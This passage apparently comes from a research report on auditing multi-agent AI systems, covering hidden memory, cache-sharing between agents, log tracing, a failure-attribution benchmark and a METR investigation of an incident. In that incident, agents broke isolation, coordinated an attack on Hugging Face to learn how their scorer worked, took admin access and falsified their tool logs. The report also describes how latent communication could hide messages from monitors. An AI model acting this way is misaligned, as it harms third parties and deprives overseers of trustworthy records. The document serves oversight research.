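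Scripts also remove the limit on serial work, since a program can run millions of dependent steps outside the model. A script can combine results from many sessions, so no single forward pass would need to take in all the pieces of a divided plan. But a program is much easier to study than a network. Even when its code is long or confusing, an investigator can run it on other inputs or pause it between instructions.

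### Readable and unreadable memory

An agent can keep its memory in notes, tables and code, which people can read. It could also store activations, which people can't read directly, for example by saving a KV cache and reloading it in a later session.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the two kinds of memory by their effect on opaque serial depth. Readable memory leaves the depth unchanged, because each stored note is a readable point and the count starts again there. Unreadable memory provides no such point. Suppose a model loads a vector from memory, uses it as input to a forward pass of depth d, and saves the resulting vector for next time. After k rounds, the longest chain of hidden operations behind the stored vector can be as long as

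k × d.

For Gemma 3 27B with its longest context, d is at most 11,662, so one round an hour for a year (8,760 rounds) gives a chain of up to 102 million operations. The number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the context length stay the same, so these three quantities alone cannot bound the length of the chain.

A developer could instead get a bound by counting how often the model runs or writes to memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that bound to be too high to provide any assurance. However, a model with unlimited depth might make little use of it, because it would have to learn to continue a calculation from one stored vector to the next, and training on single conversations gives it no practice at that.

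Storing activations does not always add depth. Companies can save the KV cache of a long document so that the model doesn't have to process the document again in later conversations. If the model computed that cache from recorded text in the ordinary way, saving it adds no hidden steps.

Measuring depth can also fail to reveal a problem when agents share caches. Redwood Research warns that passing parts of a KV cache from one agent to another could allow worrying hidden communication while adding little depth. In a few operations, the receiving agent might learn a fact or an instruction that would not appear in a log of written messages.

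### Agents that exchange caches and hidden states

Researchers have built these systems mainly to make teams of models faster and more accurate, since agents that pass activations to each other don't have to write out their messages.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models, which they call the Sharer and the Receiver. Both read the same question and compute their own caches. A small network called a fuser then uses the Sharer's cache to change the Receiver's. At layer n of the Receiver, the new cache is

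C′(n) = C(n) + F_n( C(n), S(m) ),

where C(n) is the Receiver's own cache, S(m) is the Sharer's cache at the corresponding layer m, and F_n is the part of the fuser for that layer. A learned gate turns off the addition at layers where it does not help. The Receiver then answers the question from the changed cache. Training adjusts only the fuser and leaves both models as they were.

The table gives averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The Receiver was Qwen3-0.6B and the Sharer was Qwen2.5-0.5B, both very small models.

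| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Sharer sends the Receiver a written analysis | 42.6% |
| Cache exchange between two copies of the Receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache exchange between Sharer and Receiver | 48.0% |

Exchanging caches beat exchanging text by 5.4 percentage points. The lead was 4.2 points with a second Sharer and 3.1 with a third. Exchanging caches was also faster. On one test, an answer took 0.45 seconds instead of 1.6 because the Sharer no longer had to write roughly 80 tokens.

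But the caches had an advantage over text in this comparison, because the fuser was trained on 500,000 examples and the models that exchanged text got no extra training. Most of the gain also doesn't come from the knowledge of a second, different model, since two copies of the same model did nearly as well (fourth row).

The transcript of such an exchange contains the question and the answer but no message. If an investigator reran the Receiver on that transcript, the resulting cache would differ from the one the Receiver used to answer. To reproduce the original cache, the investigator would also need the Sharer, the fuser and a record of how the software connected them. Fu and colleagues list the lack of written messages as a possible privacy advantage because it limits how much content the models expose, but it is a drawback for monitoring.

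LatentMAS removes the written reasoning as well as the messages. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, give four copies of one model the roles of planner, critic, refiner and solver, and the system works as follows:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. It produces continuous thoughts, usually 40 to 80 of them, instead of written tokens. A fixed matrix converts each top-layer state into something closer to a token embedding before the model reads it.
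3. The software places the planner's keys and values from every layer in front of the critic's own.
4. The critic and then the refiner do the same, so the shared cache grows with each agent.
5. The solver reads the whole cache and writes the answer in words.

The first three agents take 40 hidden steps each, so the system runs 120 hidden steps in a row before it writes anything. Adding another agent would make this sequence longer.

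This method requires no training. Zou and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.6% over a single model but only 2.8% over a team that communicates in text. In another arrangement, where several specialists report to a summariser, the improvement over text was 4.6%. On a set of medical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0% alone, 75.0% as a text-based team and 75.3% as a latent team, so nearly all of the gain came from using a team. The latent team's advantage over text is clearer in efficiency. With four agents, it ran about four times as fast and wrote 71% fewer tokens.

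Zou and colleagues also prove that reproducing one hidden state exactly in text could take hundreds of tokens, about 471 for Qwen3-14B. The proof assumes that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. It concerns how much a hidden state can hold and doesn't measure how much information the agents actually passed on. In another theorem, they call the transfer of the cache "lossless", meaning that the next agent gets the same result as if it had processed the earlier agent's states itself, though a person may still be unable to read those states.

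Some evidence suggests that people could learn to read the hidden states. On 300 medical questions, the states occupied nearly the same region of the embedding space as the words that a text-based team wrote, though this overlap does not show what any particular state means. Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" that converts hidden states into text, which could help auditors if the text includes whatever the next agent uses. To check that it does, auditors would have to change the information in the cache that the text describes and see whether the next agent's behavior changed to match.

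Other groups are developing the idea. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Interlat, a system whose agents send each other their last hidden states. Two papers from October 2026 use arrangements like LatentMAS's, in which only the last agent writes text. *SkillMem* (2026) adds an external memory of skills, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies how agents can exchange caches more efficiently.

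### Tracing a result through logs

When agents communicate through readable files and messages, an investigator can trace a result by following the records of who read and wrote what. For the payment of 288 euros, the steps would be:

1. Find the tool call that brought 288 into Tuesday's session.
2. Identify the version of the file that the call returned.
3. Find the program that wrote this version, along with its code and its inputs.
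4. Repeat this for each input until every path ends at a person, an outside source or something the model wrote.

In this example, the path ends at the 240 that the model wrote on Monday. The investigator can then read Monday's transcript and, if necessary, build an attribution graph for the 240. Log tracing therefore covers the part of the path that circuit analysis cannot, and the investigator can switch between the two methods at the tokens that pass between the model and its tools.

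This works only if the system keeps every version of a file and records reads as well as writes. The records also have to be stored where the agents can't change them.

Even complete logs show only which data an agent had access to, not which data it used. If an agent opened ten files, all ten would be possible sources of its answer. If every file had itself been written from ten others, there would be 100 possible sources one step further back and 1,000 the step before that. An investigator can narrow them down by changing one file, rerunning the later steps and checking whether the answer changes, much as activation patching does inside a model. Because sampling is random, each test needs several runs. Rerunning steps that affected outside systems could also do harm unless the investigator first builds a safe copy of those systems.

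### How METR reconstructed the behaviour of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large number of agents on hacking tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but many of them found a way to leave messages in a shared storage area. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

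The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the messages and files in the main storage area and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought. Messages were often hard to understand without their context, and each transcript covered only one agent's part in the events. The investigators matched messages to the commands that wrote and read them, which let them connect the agents' reasoning with what the agents did together.

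To test how complete the transcripts were, METR took 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the command that wrote each one. The AI agent found the exact command for 93 and a likely author for six more. One message came from a program that another agent had left running in the background, which posted a message whenever a certain file-archiving tool ran. The message appeared about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. Like the tax script, this program produced each output without a forward pass, so explaining the message requires the earlier command that started the program.

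The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators looked for tool outputs that showed the current time and estimated the times of the actions in between. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

The investigators used these links to describe behaviour that no single transcript would show. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point taken on work from one coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. Judging from their chains of thought, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked. The investigators reached these findings without examining activations. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

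The choice of transcripts greatly affected what the investigators could learn. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A larger set came from a simple search for agents that had used the main storage area, and METR estimates that it covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. The investigators needed this larger set to sort messages by project and establish the order of events. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own tool logs.

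METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contain such false entries. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it points out that skilled enough tampering might leave no trace. The copy of the messages also omits what some agents sent through other channels. Agents had gained administrator access to the storage system by the time OpenAI made that copy, so METR can't rule out that they had changed or deleted messages.

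Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them.

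The messages in this incident were text, so the hard part was finding, connecting and trusting the records. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, the investigators could not have matched the wording of a message to the command that wrote it. They would have had to save the cached vectors and decode them, probably with access to the model.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Deciding which agent's action caused an outcome is harder than tracing a message to its author. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this problem. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents trying to answer questions that required web searches, files and other tools. For each failure, a language model has to name the responsible agent and the exact step where things went wrong.

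The benchmark defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z(τ) is 1 when run τ fails and 0 when it succeeds, an action by agent i at step t is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with that action corrected) = 0,

assuming that the later steps also adjust to the correction. If several actions qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. Three experts labelled the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They settled the difficult cases by discussion.

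Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. The table averages results from automatically generated teams and one team designed by people, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
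| Repeatedly choose the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. When the model read the whole log, it had more evidence about each agent's part in the failure, but it found the exact step less often than random guessing would. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all the methods scored close to zero on finding the exact step.

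An approximate location is enough for some purposes. On the logs of the human-designed team, reading the whole log at once put the error within five steps of the right place 43% of the time. A combined method, which named an agent from the whole log and then checked that agent's steps one by one, found the exact step in 12.3% of these failures, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. Reasoning models also missed the exact step in most of these failures. Reading one step at a time, OpenAI's o1 found it in 13.8% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 6.9%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o.

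These scores are from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do much better. In METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol traced 93 of 100 messages to an exact command, which is more recent evidence that AI agents can search very long records. But the model had specific text to look for. To find the cause of a failure, a model must also judge what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and METR had less encouraging results when its analysis agents had to use judgement.

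The definition of a decisive error also fits a joint plan badly. If four agents each contribute a necessary part of a harmful result, correcting any one agent's action would prevent it. All four actions therefore qualify as decisive errors, but the benchmark counts only the earliest, which may look harmless without the other three. The benchmark also starts from tasks known to have failed. Agents that carried out a concealed plan while completing their assigned task correctly would leave no failure to investigate.
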